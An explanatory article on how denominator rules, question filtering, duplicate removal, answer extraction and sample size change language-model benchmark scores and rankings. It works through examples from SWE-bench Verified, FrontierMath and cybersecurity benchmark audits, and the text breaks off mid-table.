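# How Filtering, Duplicates, Answer Extraction and Sample Sizes Affect Comparisons Between Language Models

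## How a benchmark score is computed

A benchmark for a language model is a set of questions or tasks that come with known answers, or with tests that check whether the model's output works. Developers, researchers and government institutes use benchmarks to measure what models can do and to compare them. They usually publish the result as a single percentage, either the accuracy (the share of questions the model got right) or the error rate (the share it got wrong). The evaluator's choices affect both the numerator and the denominator of these fractions. The evaluator has to pick the questions, word the instructions, find the answer in a response that may be several pages long, and decide what to do when a response contains no answer. Two evaluators can make different choices and still publish their results under the same benchmark's name.

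### From question to number

A benchmark is made up of items. Each item is one question or task, together with its reference answer or test, and N is the number of items in the whole benchmark. GPQA-Diamond, a widely used set of multiple-choice science questions, has N = 198. It is one of the simplest benchmarks, since each item is a question with four options.

The evaluator puts each item into a prompt before giving it to the model. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, compared how four public code libraries do this for GPQA-Diamond. EleutherAI's library includes an instruction to think step by step but none on how to present the answer. OpenAI's simple-evals also includes a step-by-step instruction but requires a last line in a fixed format. Groq's openbench keeps the fixed last line and omits the step-by-step instruction, and OpenAI's code for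 its gpt-oss models includes only an instruction to answer with a letter. The default temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each next word, ranges from 0 in EleutherAI's library to 1.0 in the gpt-oss code. These differences seem to do little harm on this benchmark, since the scores that developers report match those of independent runs, according to Epoch AI.

The model then generates a response, which is the full text it produces for the item or, if it works as an agent with tools, the full record of its actions. Responses can fail for reasons that have little to do with the model's ability. When Epoch AI ran the same open models through different hosting companies, some hosts returned empty or cut-off text, some rejected requests because of rate limits, and some enforced a lower length limit than they advertised. A response is unusable if it yields no gradable answer,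 for whatever reason.

The response then goes to a scorer, where an extractor picks out the final answer and a rule compares it with the reference. For multiple-choice items, the extractor is typically a search pattern that looks for a letter, and it can miss a correct answer that the model phrased in an unexpected way. Coding benchmarks run the model's code against a suite of tests, and other benchmarks use a second language model to grade the response. For agents, evaluators must also choose what to grade. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of an attempt from its outcome. An agent may end by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

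The software that does all this, from sending out items to adding up scores, is called the harness. People also use "agent harness" for the program that lets a model call tools and act. Another common name for that program is "scaffold", which avoids confusing the two.

The last step is to average the item scores, which in the simplest case are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the evaluator runs each item several times, the attempts can be combined in more than one way. Suppose an agent succeeds on 75% of independent attempts at a task. Anthropic calculates that the chance of three attempts all succeeding is about 42%. The chance that at least one of the three succeeds is about 98%. Benchmarks report both kinds of figure.

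A model's evaluated sample is the set of items that count toward its score. The score is averaged over the n items in this sample, and n can be smaller than N. For example, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure issues. The denominator rule determines which items count, and the error rate is the number of items scored as wrong divided by n.

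The rule for which items count is often a default setting in the harness, and few readers of the score will look it up. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) harness, leaves out items that end in a technical error or that the scorer marks as unscored. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four items: one right, one wrong, one interrupted by an error and one unscored. Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2. If the evaluator turns on an option that also scores interrupted attempts, and the interrupted item is scored as wrong, the accuracy is 1/3. Counting all four items would make it 1/4.

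### The score as the output of a pipeline

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write this chain of steps as a nested formula. For a model m on a given benchmark, the score is

S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

The formula is applied from the inside out. D is the dataset, P turns its items into prompts, and I (for inference) is the procedure for generating the model's responses. E extracts and scores the answers, and A aggregates the results into one number. Berriche and colleagues place the denominator rule in E. The model appears only once in the formula, and the evaluator chooses everything else.

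A fault at one stage can pass through the later ones and make a model look poor. The cybersecurity benchmark SecEval limits each response to five tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Berriche and colleagues ran it on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 through a service that accepts no limit below 16, so the service rejected all 2,189 requests. SecEval's code stored the error messages as responses, and the extractor searched them for the letters A to D and occasionally found one that matched the reference answer. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%, compared with 81.4% when the limit was 16 tokens.

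The formula comes from an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, which together contain 23 tasks and 48,662 scored questions. The benchmarks range in size from 100 to 30,000 questions. Berriche and colleagues ran 10 models in April and May 2026: GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, four general models with public weights, and four that their developers had specialised for cybersecurity. They first reconstructed each benchmark's own pipeline from its paper and released code. They often had to guess, because for 44 of the 72 settings they checked, the documentation either gave no value or conflicted with the code. They then ran everything again on a common harness, with uniform settings wherever the task allowed.

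Where possible, Berriche and colleagues changed a single setting and measured the effect by re-scoring or re-generation. Re-scoring applies a new extractor or denominator rule to stored responses, so any difference in score comes from the rule. Re-generation produces new responses and is necessary when the prompt or generation settings change. For a few faults neither method was available, so they compared the affected model with the median of the unaffected ones. That is weaker evidence, since the models may also differ in ability. The audit covers only one field and does not measure how much scores vary when the same model answers the same questions twice. The re-scoring results don't depend on this variation, and they are most directly relevant to denominators.

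### One set of responses, two rankings

An invented example shows how a denominator rule can affect a comparison. Two models are given the same 1,000 questions. Model A gives 950 usable responses, of which 190 are wrong. Model B gives 700 usable responses, of which 105 are wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions (N) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Right | 760 | 595 |
| Wrong | 190 | 105 |
| Unusable | 50 | 300 |
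| Error rate over usable responses | 20.0% | 15.0% |
| Error rate over all questions, unusable counted as wrong | 24.0% | 40.5% |

If n is the number of usable responses, B is ahead by 5 points. If n is 1,000 and unusable responses count as wrong, A is ahead by 16.5 points. If u is the share of responses that are usable and e is the error rate among them, the error rate over all questions is 1 − u(1 − e). For B, that is 1 − 0.70 × 0.85, or 40.5%. If B's accuracy on usable responses stayed at 85%, it would need about 895 usable responses out of 1,000 to overtake A when unusable responses count as wrong.

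Reversals like this happen with real models too. On one task in the audit, Primus-Nemotron was right in 100.0% of the responses the extractor could read, compared with 82.8% for Foundation-Sec. Over all questions, Primus-Nemotron scored 9.4% and Foundation-Sec scored 43.4%.

The two rows of the table measure different things, so neither is the true error rate. The first row shows how often the model is wrong when it answers. That matters to someone who can pass the blanks to a person or to another model and mainly fears a wrong answer that looks right. The second row shows how often the user fails to get a right answer, which is the better guide for someone with no fallback. Even the first comparison needs some care, because A's 950 questions and B's 700 are different sets, and B may have failed to answer the hard ones.

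Epoch AI handles failed requests differently depending on what it is measuring. When it tested hosting companies, it retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed, because the test was partly meant to measure the host's reliability. The scores on its public benchmarking page are meant to measure the models, so it resolves the errors before reporting a result, except in pathological cases.

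### Uneven effects and sampling noise

Some choices change every model's score by about the same amount. If 20 of the 1,000 questions have a wrong reference answer and every model answers them correctly, each model's error rate over all questions rises by 2 percentage points. The published error rates are then too high, but the differences between models don't change. A choice distorts comparisons when it affects models differently, which can happen even if the evaluator applies it identically to all of them, as with SecEval's five-token limit.

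Temperature and related settings are a milder case. The paper that introduced CyberMetric, another benchmark in the audit, specifies settings that make generation fairly random, while the released code uses the defaults. Berriche and colleagues ran the same 500 questions with the paper's settings and with no randomness. For eight of the 10 models, the scores differed by 3 points or less. Primus-Nemotron scored 11.4 points higher with the paper's settings, and Primus-Merged scored 40 points higher, mostly because it then put its answers in the format the extractor recognized. The difference for GPT-5.4 was 0.2 points, so testing that model alone would have suggested that the choice of settings was harmless.

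How similarly evaluators should treat models depends partly on the purpose of the evaluation. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends always using the same scoring criteria and graders for all models. It allows more variation in prompts and generation settings, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model can do. This distinction is sensible, but a shared scoring rule can still affect models unequally. In the invented example, leaving out unusable responses for both models removes 50 of A's responses and 300 of B's.

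All of these effects are systematic, so they recur when the same pipeline is run again. Sampling noise is a different source of error. A benchmark contains only some of the questions its makers could have asked, and a model that did slightly better on these might have done slightly worse on others. The usual measure of this noise is the standard error, which for an error rate p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). On GPQA-Diamond, a model that gets 77% right has a standard error of about 3 points. Epoch AI ran a gpt-oss model with different prompts and temperatures and got averages between 74% and 80%, but gave these differences little weight because of the standard error. Repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much.

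Adding questions reduces random noise but does not correct a systematic distortion. In the invented example, if the two models' results are treated as independent, the 5-point gap in B's favour has a standard error of about 1.9 points, and the 16.5-point gap in A's favour has a standard error of about 2.1 points. Both gaps are too large to attribute to chance. With 100,000 questions and the same proportions, the standard errors would shrink to a tenth of their size, but the two gaps would still favour different models.

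For example, RedSage-Bench, the largest benchmark in the audit, has 30,000 questions, so its scores on the common harness have a margin of error of only about 0.4 points either way. But its released settings stop generation at the first line break, and the model Qwen3.6 produces a line break in its preliminary reasoning, before any answer, so it scored 0.0%. When Berriche and colleagues removed the cut-off and let the model generate enough text to finish, it scored 85.9%.

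The size of the noise depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, performance on the wider population of similar questions. The standard error given above is appropriate for generalized accuracy. It overstates the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy, because the questions are fixed and the only randomness comes from the model's inconsistency between attempts. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond even when the data don't show which is better at questions of that kind.

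## Filtering questions before models are scored

Benchmark makers and evaluators often remove items before computing scores, using rules called filters. A fault filter removes broken items, such as those with a wrong reference answer, ambiguous wording or tests that reject correct work. A difficulty filter removes items that are too easy or too hard. A model-based filter removes items that a chosen model already answers correctly, usually to make the benchmark harder.

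The same arithmetic applies to all of them. Suppose a model answers a share p of all items correctly, the filter removes a share f of the items, and the model had answered a share q of the removed items correctly. Its score after filtering is

(p − fq) / (1 − f)

and the change in its score is f(p − q) / (1 − f). A model therefore gains if it did worse on the removed items than on the benchmark as a whole, and loses if it did better. Two models that start level stay level only if they did equally well on the removed items.

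### What each filter leaves behind

A fault filter keeps only the items whose answers reviewers judged trustworthy. Removing the rest usually raises strong models' scores the most. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items have wrong reference answers and no model gets credit for them. A model that answers 95% of the sound items correctly scores 85.5% before the filter and 95% after it. A model that answers half of the sound items correctly goes from 45% to 50%. The order is the same, but the gap grows from 40.5 points to 45.

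A difficulty filter keeps questions from one band of difficulty, which favors models that do relatively well in that band. Suppose a benchmark is half easy and half hard. A model that gets 95% of the easy items and 45% of the hard ones scores 70%, as does a model that gets 85% and 55%. Removing the easy half puts the second model 10 points ahead. Dropping only the items that every model gets right cannot change the models' order, but it widens the gaps between their scores. If two models score 90% and 80% on 1,000 items and the benchmark's makers drop 500 that both got right, the scores become 80% and 60%. Both error rates double, so their ratio is still two to one.

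A model-based filter keeps only the items that one particular model failed, which can drastically change comparisons. Suppose models F and G each answer 600 of 1,000 items correctly, including 450 that both get right. Then F alone answers 150 items correctly, G alone answers another 150 correctly, and both fail the remaining 250.

| Items kept | n | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 1,000 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
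| Items F got wrong | 400 | 0.0% | 37.5% |
| Items G got wrong | 400 | 37.5% | 0.0% |
| Items that at least one of them got wrong | 550 | 27.3% | 27.3% |

Dropping every item that F got right leaves 400 items, on which F scores 0% and G scores 37.5%, although they scored the same before filtering. This filtering most favors models whose correct answers overlap least with F's. A third model that also got 600 items right, but shared 550 of them with F, would score 12.5%. A newer version of F, or a model with similar training data, could easily overlap with F this much. If the evaluator runs F again, F will probably get a few of the 400 items right, because models are inconsistent between attempts, but it will still be at a large disadvantage.

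Such a set can show whether later models can do what F could not do at the time. Benchmark makers have used a related technique, adversarial filtering, since at least 2019, as Truong, Tu and colleagues note in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025). But it is a mistake to put F's own score on the same chart as the other models' scores.

Model-based filters also raise the proportion of faulty items. If 50 of the 1,000 items have a wrong reference answer and F fails all of them, faulty items make up 5% of the original benchmark and 12.5% of the 400 that remain. Any set of items selected because a good model failed them should be checked for faults.

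### How OpenAI selected SWE-bench Verified

The coding benchmark SWE-bench takes its tasks from resolved issues in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue description and the code, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. Most of these tests come from the human developers' original change, so passing them sometimes requires details that are not in the description. In one task, the fix must raise a warning with the exact wording that the developers had settled on in a separate discussion.

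OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a filter for faulty tasks. OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified its description was and on whether its tests might reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any developer gave it a 2 or a 3 on either measure. Developers flagged 38.3% of tasks for their descriptions and 61.1% for their tests. With other problems included, the filter removed 68.3% of tasks, which left about 540. To get to 500, OpenAI kept as many as possible of the tasks that the developers expected to take more than an hour and chose the rest at random.

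GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on SWE-bench to 33.2% on the new set. Using the formula above as a rough guide, its score would have risen to about 50% if it had solved none of the dropped tasks. The rise to 33.2% implies that it had solved around 8% of them. Some of the dropped tasks could therefore be solved, which fits OpenAI's view that the filter was probably overzealous.

The filter also shifted the benchmark towards quick tasks. Developers estimated that 77.8% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, compared with 91% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The easier mix could therefore explain part of the higher score. OpenAI checked this by comparing scores within bands of estimated difficulty. Filtering purely by difficulty changes how many tasks each band contains but should not change the scores within each band. This is roughly what OpenAI found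 in SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset chosen to be easier, where the best agents scored 43% compared with 20% on the full benchmark. In SWE-bench Verified, scores also rose within the bands, most clearly in the two easiest, which contain most of the tasks. This is good evidence that the filter removed many infeasible tasks. It is less conclusive about how many sound but hard tasks the filter also removed, because each band is broad and the harder tasks within it may also be the ones that reviewers find underspecified.

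### The 2026 audit, and what a review of failures misses

By early 2026 the best models had reached 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, and progress had slowed. To find out whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. Another team rechecked every problem the engineers raised. At least 59.4% of these tasks were flawed, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

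In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and enforced one particular implementation. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for requirements that were not in the description. For example, one task's tests cover three separate bugs in a mathematics library, although the description mentions only one. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

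These percentages apply only to o3's failures. They correspond to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, and the audit did not cover 362 of the 500 tasks. If no legitimate solution could pass any of the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, only a little above where the best models already were. All of these tasks had passed the 2024 review, in which a single objection was enough to remove a task.

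An audit that reviews only failures can find correct work that the tests rejected, but not incorrect work that they accepted. Suppose a model passes 700 of 1,000 tasks, but 40 of those passes are bad fixes that the tests were too weak to catch, and 60 of the 300 failures are good fixes that the tests rejected. The accurate score is 72%. Correcting only the failures raises the score from 70% to 76%, which is further from the accurate score than the original was.

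OpenAI found signs of inflated scores when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning referred to a later release of the software that had introduced it. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task benchmark. OpenAI attributed such results to training data that overlapped with the benchmark, stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same.

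In a second case, faculty and graduate researchers reviewed problems, reference solutions and responses from six physics benchmarks (Sous, 2026, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*). They traced most of the audited responses originally marked wrong to grading errors, wrong reference solutions or unclear questions. On HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 47.3% over four attempts before the experts repaired or excluded the flawed problems, and 78.7% afterwards. On CMT-Benchmark, its average rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. On CritPt, it solved 51 of the 54 remaining challenges at least once in four attempts, a more lenient measure than an average.

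The corrected scores cover only the problems kept after the review, so the 31-point rise on HLE-Physics reflects changes to both the marks and the set of questions. The finding about responses marked as wrong concerns only faults that lower scores. It is strong evidence that the published scores were far too low, but the corrected scores are probably less precise than their decimal places suggest.

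### FrontierMath version 2

Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of difficult mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is at research level. In October 2025 Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems, but assumed an error rate of 10% in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* to be conservative. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow.

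Epoch AI released version 2 on June 12, 2026. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives these figures:

| | Version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The revision repaired or removed 147 of the 350 problems (42%). Repairs far outnumbered removals, so the revision was only partly a filter. Tier 4 lost 14% of its problems, while Tiers 1 to 3 lost less than 2%.

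Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that model rankings after the rescoring were similar to before and that scores were higher across the board. Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. Similar rankings and higher scores would be expected if almost no model had received credit on the faulty problems. A wrong reference answer to a hard mathematics problem is unlikely to match any model's answer, so each model loses points roughly in proportion to its ability and the ranking changes little.

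If no model could get credit for a faulty problem, the maximum score on version 1 of Tiers 1 to 3 was about 57%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on those tiers under version 1. The model may therefore have solved most of the problems that had a correct reference answer, although readers at the time would have compared its score with 100% and concluded that it failed half of the problems. The maximum was probably somewhat higher than 57%, since some faulty problems may still have had a correct answer.

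Figures for the same model on both versions are available only second-hand. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post that draws partly on other leaderboards, puts GPT-5.5 at 35.4% on Tier 4 before the revision and 72.5% after it. Epoch AI scores models on the unpublished problems. Tier 4 had 48 of these in version 1 and has 41 in version 2, so 35.4% corresponds to 17 correct answers out of 48. If GPT-5.5 had failed all seven removed problems, removing them would raise its score to 41.5%. If it had also failed all 12 corrected problems before the revision and solved them afterwards, it would reach 29 out of 41, or 70.7%, which is still below the reported score. Either the model also did better on some unchanged problems in the new run, or the two runs differed in some other way, so the whole 37-point rise cannot safely be attributed to the revision.

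In the same post, the score of AI co-mathematician, a Google system, rose from 48% to 75.6%, while its lead over GPT-5.5 shrank from about 13 points to 3. This comparison is also weak, because the other models' runs had a cap on computation and the Google system's first run did not.

### Finding faulty items from response patterns

Expert review of every item is expensive, so it helps to know where to look. Truong and colleagues, a group at Stanford, used a method from educational testing that needs only a table of which models got which items right. They started from the usual practice of summing up a model's performance in its average score. If that average really captures everything the results reveal about a model's ability, then the results must follow an equation known as the Rasch model:

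P(model i answers item j correctly) = σ(θᵢ − zⱼ)

Here θᵢ is the ability of model i, zⱼ is the difficulty of item j, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. In this equation, a more able model has a better chance on every item, so across a group of models, success on one item should correlate with success on any other. If strong models fail an item and weak models succeed on it, the reference answer may be wrong, the question may be ambiguous, or the scorer may be rejecting a valid way of writing the answer.

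Truong and colleagues measured this in three ways and used one of them, the average correlation between an item and all the others, to select items for expert review. For each of nine benchmarks, they used results from 40 to 91 models and gave experts the 50 most suspicious items. On the benchmark where the method worked best, the experts confirmed flaws in 42 of the 50, a precision of 84%. Stanford HAI's news item *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) wrongly presents this best result as the precision across all nine benchmarks.

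Precision also doesn't measure how many faulty items remain. Fifty items make up a fifth of the smallest benchmark in the study but less than 1% of the largest. Items that every model passes or every model fails show no pattern, so a wrong reference answer can go undetected if it causes every model to fail.

Unlike a review of failures, the method can find items that reward bad answers. One item in the safety benchmark AIR-Bench asks for a story about a scheming "bird", slang for a woman, to test whether models produce negative stereotypes. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds scored better. On another item, any response that mentioned consulting a professional received credit, whatever else it contained.

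Truong and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from the bottom to second from the top on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after the set was revised to address faulty questions. This example seems to come from an earlier revision by Joshua Vendrow and colleagues, not from the response-pattern method. Truong and colleagues cite that revision for the finding that about 5% of the questions were invalid. Such a large change is possible because leading models get nearly all of GSM8K right, so their scores are close together and a few dozen bad questions can decide the order. FrontierMath had a far higher share of faulty problems but kept a similar ranking, so the error rate alone is a poor guide to how much a ranking will change.

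### Whether cleaning favours the models that guide it

OpenAI used o3's failures to choose which tasks to audit, Epoch AI used AI to flag problems, and Truong and colleagues used disagreements among dozens of models. Cleaning a benchmark this way may favour the models used to guide it.

The objection holds for reviews of only one model's failures, which can favor that model. Suppose F and G each pass 600 of 1,000 coding tasks. Overly narrow tests reject correct work by each model on 60 tasks, 20 of which are the same for both. A reviewer who repairs the tests only for tasks F failed will raise F to 66% and G to 62%. The other 40 tasks where the tests wrongly rejected G's work go unreviewed because F passed them. Reviewing both models' failures would raise both to 66%.

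Deleting the flawed tasks can be unfair in a similar way. If an evaluator dropped the 82 flawed tasks in OpenAI's audit, two models that had each solved 400 of the original 500 could end up with different scores. A model that had solved none of the 82 would score 95.7% (400 of 418), while one that had solved 31 of them would score 88.3% (369 of 418). The lower score may be correct if the second model had memorised the fixes, but it would penalise skill if the model had worked out what the tests required. OpenAI avoided the problem by retiring the benchmark instead of publishing a trimmed version.

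Truong and colleagues' method is less exposed to this problem, because no single model decides which items look suspicious. Precision rose as they added models and drew them from more developers, and they recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least 10 organisations. The method is still biased towards the majority. If most strong models share a misconception and a few weaker ones don't, a good item looks faulty. An automatic filter would delete it and raise the strong models' scores, whereas an expert who checks the reference answer would keep it. If a wrong reference answer matches a mistake that most strong models make, the method never flags the item, so experts don't get the chance to correct it.

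Language models can also judge items without looking at how other models did on them. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) built an agent that inspects each task for missing specifications, hidden dependencies and inadequate grading. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used models to check 12 multiple-choice benchmarks against a 19-rule guide for writing exam questions. Discarding items with writing errors changed the rankings more than random deletion would explain. But the model judges are far from reliable enough to delete items unsupervised. GPT-5 agreed with human labels on writing errors 81% of the time, while labelling every item as sound would have achieved 74%. The rules can also be too strict to serve as a filter. They would remove all of HellaSwag, one of the 12 benchmarks, because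 every item in it broke at least two rules.

The objection is strong against automatic deletion and against reviews that follow one model, but much weaker where many models flag questions and people decide what to do with them. None of these studies measures the favouritism directly. Truong and colleagues measured how many flagged items were faulty, but not whether the models that guided the flagging rank higher on the cleaned benchmark. A direct test would repeat the flagging without one developer's models and check whether that developer drops in the ranking. The audits also need checking. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) examines audits that test a benchmark by making small changes to its prompts, and identifies five kinds of fault in the audit software that can produce a conclusion without being visible in the reported numbers.

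### Scores from different versions

A revised benchmark is a different test, even if its name stays the same. GPT-4o's jump from 16% to 33.2% happened without any change to the model. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath version 1, and Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the same tiers of version 2. The 37-point difference combines progress between the two models with the effect of correcting or removing 128 problems. If both scores appeared on one chart without version labels, the whole difference would look like progress.

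The minimum remedy is to put the version next to every score. The forum post *Every benchmark is broken* recommends fine-grained version control, and Epoch AI includes "v2" in the benchmark's name and keeps version 1 available. A later version is not always better. MMLU-Pro, a harder revision of the exam benchmark MMLU, added wrong options written by a language model to bring scores down. Balepur and colleagues found that this produced implausible options and questions with more than one correct answer.

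Labels prevent a false comparison, but a valid one requires the evaluator to rescore the older model. If the revision only removed items or corrected their reference answers, the evaluator can apply the new rules to stored responses, which takes little compute and avoids run-to-run noise. If the revision changed the wording of a question, the model has to run again because its old response answers a different question. If the older model is no longer available, the evaluator can still compare both models on the items that the revision didn't change, which for FrontierMath are 203 of the original 350 problems.

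## Duplicate questions and overlap with training data

A test set can contain the same question more than once, which makes that question count several times in the score. A question can also appear in a model's training data, in which case the model may have learned the answer in advance. People call both "duplicates" and often look for them with the same software, but they distort comparisons differently, because repeats within a test set are the same for every model while training overlap varies by model. Removing the overlap can therefore leave each model evaluated on a different set of questions.

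### What counts as a duplicate

Looser definitions of a duplicate catch more real copies, but they also catch more pairs of different questions.

| Type | What has to match | Usual method | Typical miss | Typical false match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Every character | Hashing, which turns each text into a short fingerprint | A copy with an extra space | Items about different figures that are missing from the text |
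| Normalised | The text after evening out case, spacing, punctuation or option order | Hashing the cleaned text | A copy with one changed word | Items that differed only in what the cleaning removed |
| Near | Most of the wording | Counting shared sequences of words or characters | Paraphrases and translations | Different questions about the same long passage |
| Semantic | The task or the knowledge it tests | Embeddings, then judgement by a person or a model | Pairs that the search never retrieves | Related questions on one topic |

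Two questions can have the same text and still be different questions. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, built a test from 15 years of Taiwan's national examinations and found 31,312 groups of repeated questions. In 27 groups, the official answers seemed to differ. In 14 of these, the question depended on a figure that was missing from the extracted text, so the same words referred to different pictures. In another nine, the answers differed only in spacing or punctuation.

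Which items count as duplicates also depends on which parts of an item are hashed. Huang and colleagues hash the question together with its sorted options, so a reprint with shuffled options still matches. Taiwan's exams often reuse a question with new options. In a sample of 22,021 items, 247 different items share 119 question texts, so matching on the question alone would have wrongly discarded 128 of them.

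Near duplicates are usually identified by Jaccard similarity, the number of short sequences two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, applied this measure to 200 questions using eight-character sequences. No two questions were identical after normalisation, so hashing would have found no duplicates. At a similarity threshold of 0.80, *FUSE* counted 38 questions as redundant, leaving 162. All 38 came from ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory protocols. Similarity alone does not show that such questions are interchangeable, because two questions that quote the same long protocol share most of their text even if they ask about different steps.

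Embeddings can find paraphrases that share few words. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and cosine similarity measures how closely two of these lists point in the same direction. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched training data for copies of coding problems. Among the pairs they sampled with a cosine similarity above 0.8, only 60–85% were semantic duplicates. Embeddings can also miss near copies. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), the embedding similarity between a question about an election and its near copy fell below the threshold, but a simpler, word-based screen caught the copy.

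Thresholds vary widely. *DecomposeRL* (2026) removes training examples at a cosine similarity of 0.70, while *MS-Exam-Gen* (2026) uses 0.90 for some of its exam questions. File order can also matter, because *DecomposeRL* keeps the first of several similar texts and removes the rest. Suppose A resembles B and B resembles C, but A does not resemble C. Starting from A keeps A and C, whereas starting from B keeps only B. Two evaluators with the same data and threshold could therefore end up with different sample sizes.

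A person or a model can then judge the pairs that an embedding search retrieves. *IronLLM* (2026) counts a pair only if both the meaning and the thing being tested match, so it doesn't count related questions that were written independently. Spiesberger and colleagues checked their model judge against a hand-labelled sample of 190. It recognised at least 96% of equivalent pairs and wrongly matched at most 5.5% of non-duplicates. It did much worse on pairs in which one task was only part of the other, missing 30.4% on one benchmark and 16.5% on another.

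### How repeats change a score

Suppose a test file has 1,000 rows, with 700 items that appear once and 100 that appear three times each. A model gets 60% of the items that appear once and 90% of the repeated items right, and gives the same answer to every copy. It gets 420 + 270 = 690 rows right, a score of 69.0%. If the evaluator keeps one copy of each item, the model gets 420 + 90 = 510 out of 800 right, or 63.75%.

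Like any other filter, removing the 200 extra rows can change which model is ahead. Another model might answer 66% of the unique items and 60% of the repeated ones correctly. It would score 64.2% on the full file and 65.25% on the distinct questions, so the first model would be 4.8 points ahead before the extra rows are removed and 1.5 points behind afterward.

If the copies got into the file by accident, the lower score is the better measure of the first model. If they reflect how often users ask each question, 69.0% is closer to the success rate users would see.

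Repeats also make a benchmark look larger than it is. If copies always agree, each group of copies provides only one independent result, weighted by the size of the group. Let σ² be the variance of a single result and m_c the number of copies in group c. The variance of the average is then σ² Σ m_c² / N². With n independent and equally weighted items it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

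n_eff = N² / Σ m_c²

In the example, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (700 × 1² + 100 × 3²) = 625. This is lower than the 800 distinct items because 100 of them have triple weight in the average. Deleting the extra copies would raise it to 800.

Near copies can reduce the effective sample size far below the number of distinct questions. The 200 ProtocolQA rows in *FUSE* contain 162 distinct questions, some of which appear in groups of up to 12 near copies. If the near copies in each group always gave the same result, the 200 rows would carry only as much information as 82 equally weighted questions.

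### Standard errors for related questions

Models don't always answer copies of a question the same way, and questions can be related without being copies. For such cases, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the clustered standard error, which uses the results to estimate how strongly scores on related questions are correlated.

The error in an average score is the sum of every question's deviation from the true mean, divided by n. The variance of a sum equals the sum of the covariances between all pairs of its terms, including each term paired with itself. If the questions are independent, the covariance between any two different questions is zero. Only each question's own variance remains, which gives the ordinary standard error. If the questions come in clusters, the covariances within each cluster remain as well. The true mean is unknown, so the evaluator uses the observed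 average s̄ and estimates each covariance by multiplying the two observed deviations:

SE² = (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)

Here s_ic is the score on question i in cluster c, and i and j both run over all the questions in that cluster. The terms where i and j are the same question add up to the ordinary variance, apart from a negligible correction in large samples. The other terms adjust for the relationship between questions. The double sum within a cluster is simply the square of the cluster's total deviation, so the formula can also be written as

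SE = (1/n) √( Σ_c [ Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) ]² )

In the example, s̄ is 0.69. A right answer deviates from it by 0.31 and a wrong one by −0.69. A group of three copies has three times that deviation.

| Group | Number of groups | Total deviation of each | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique, right | 420 | 0.31 | 40.4 |
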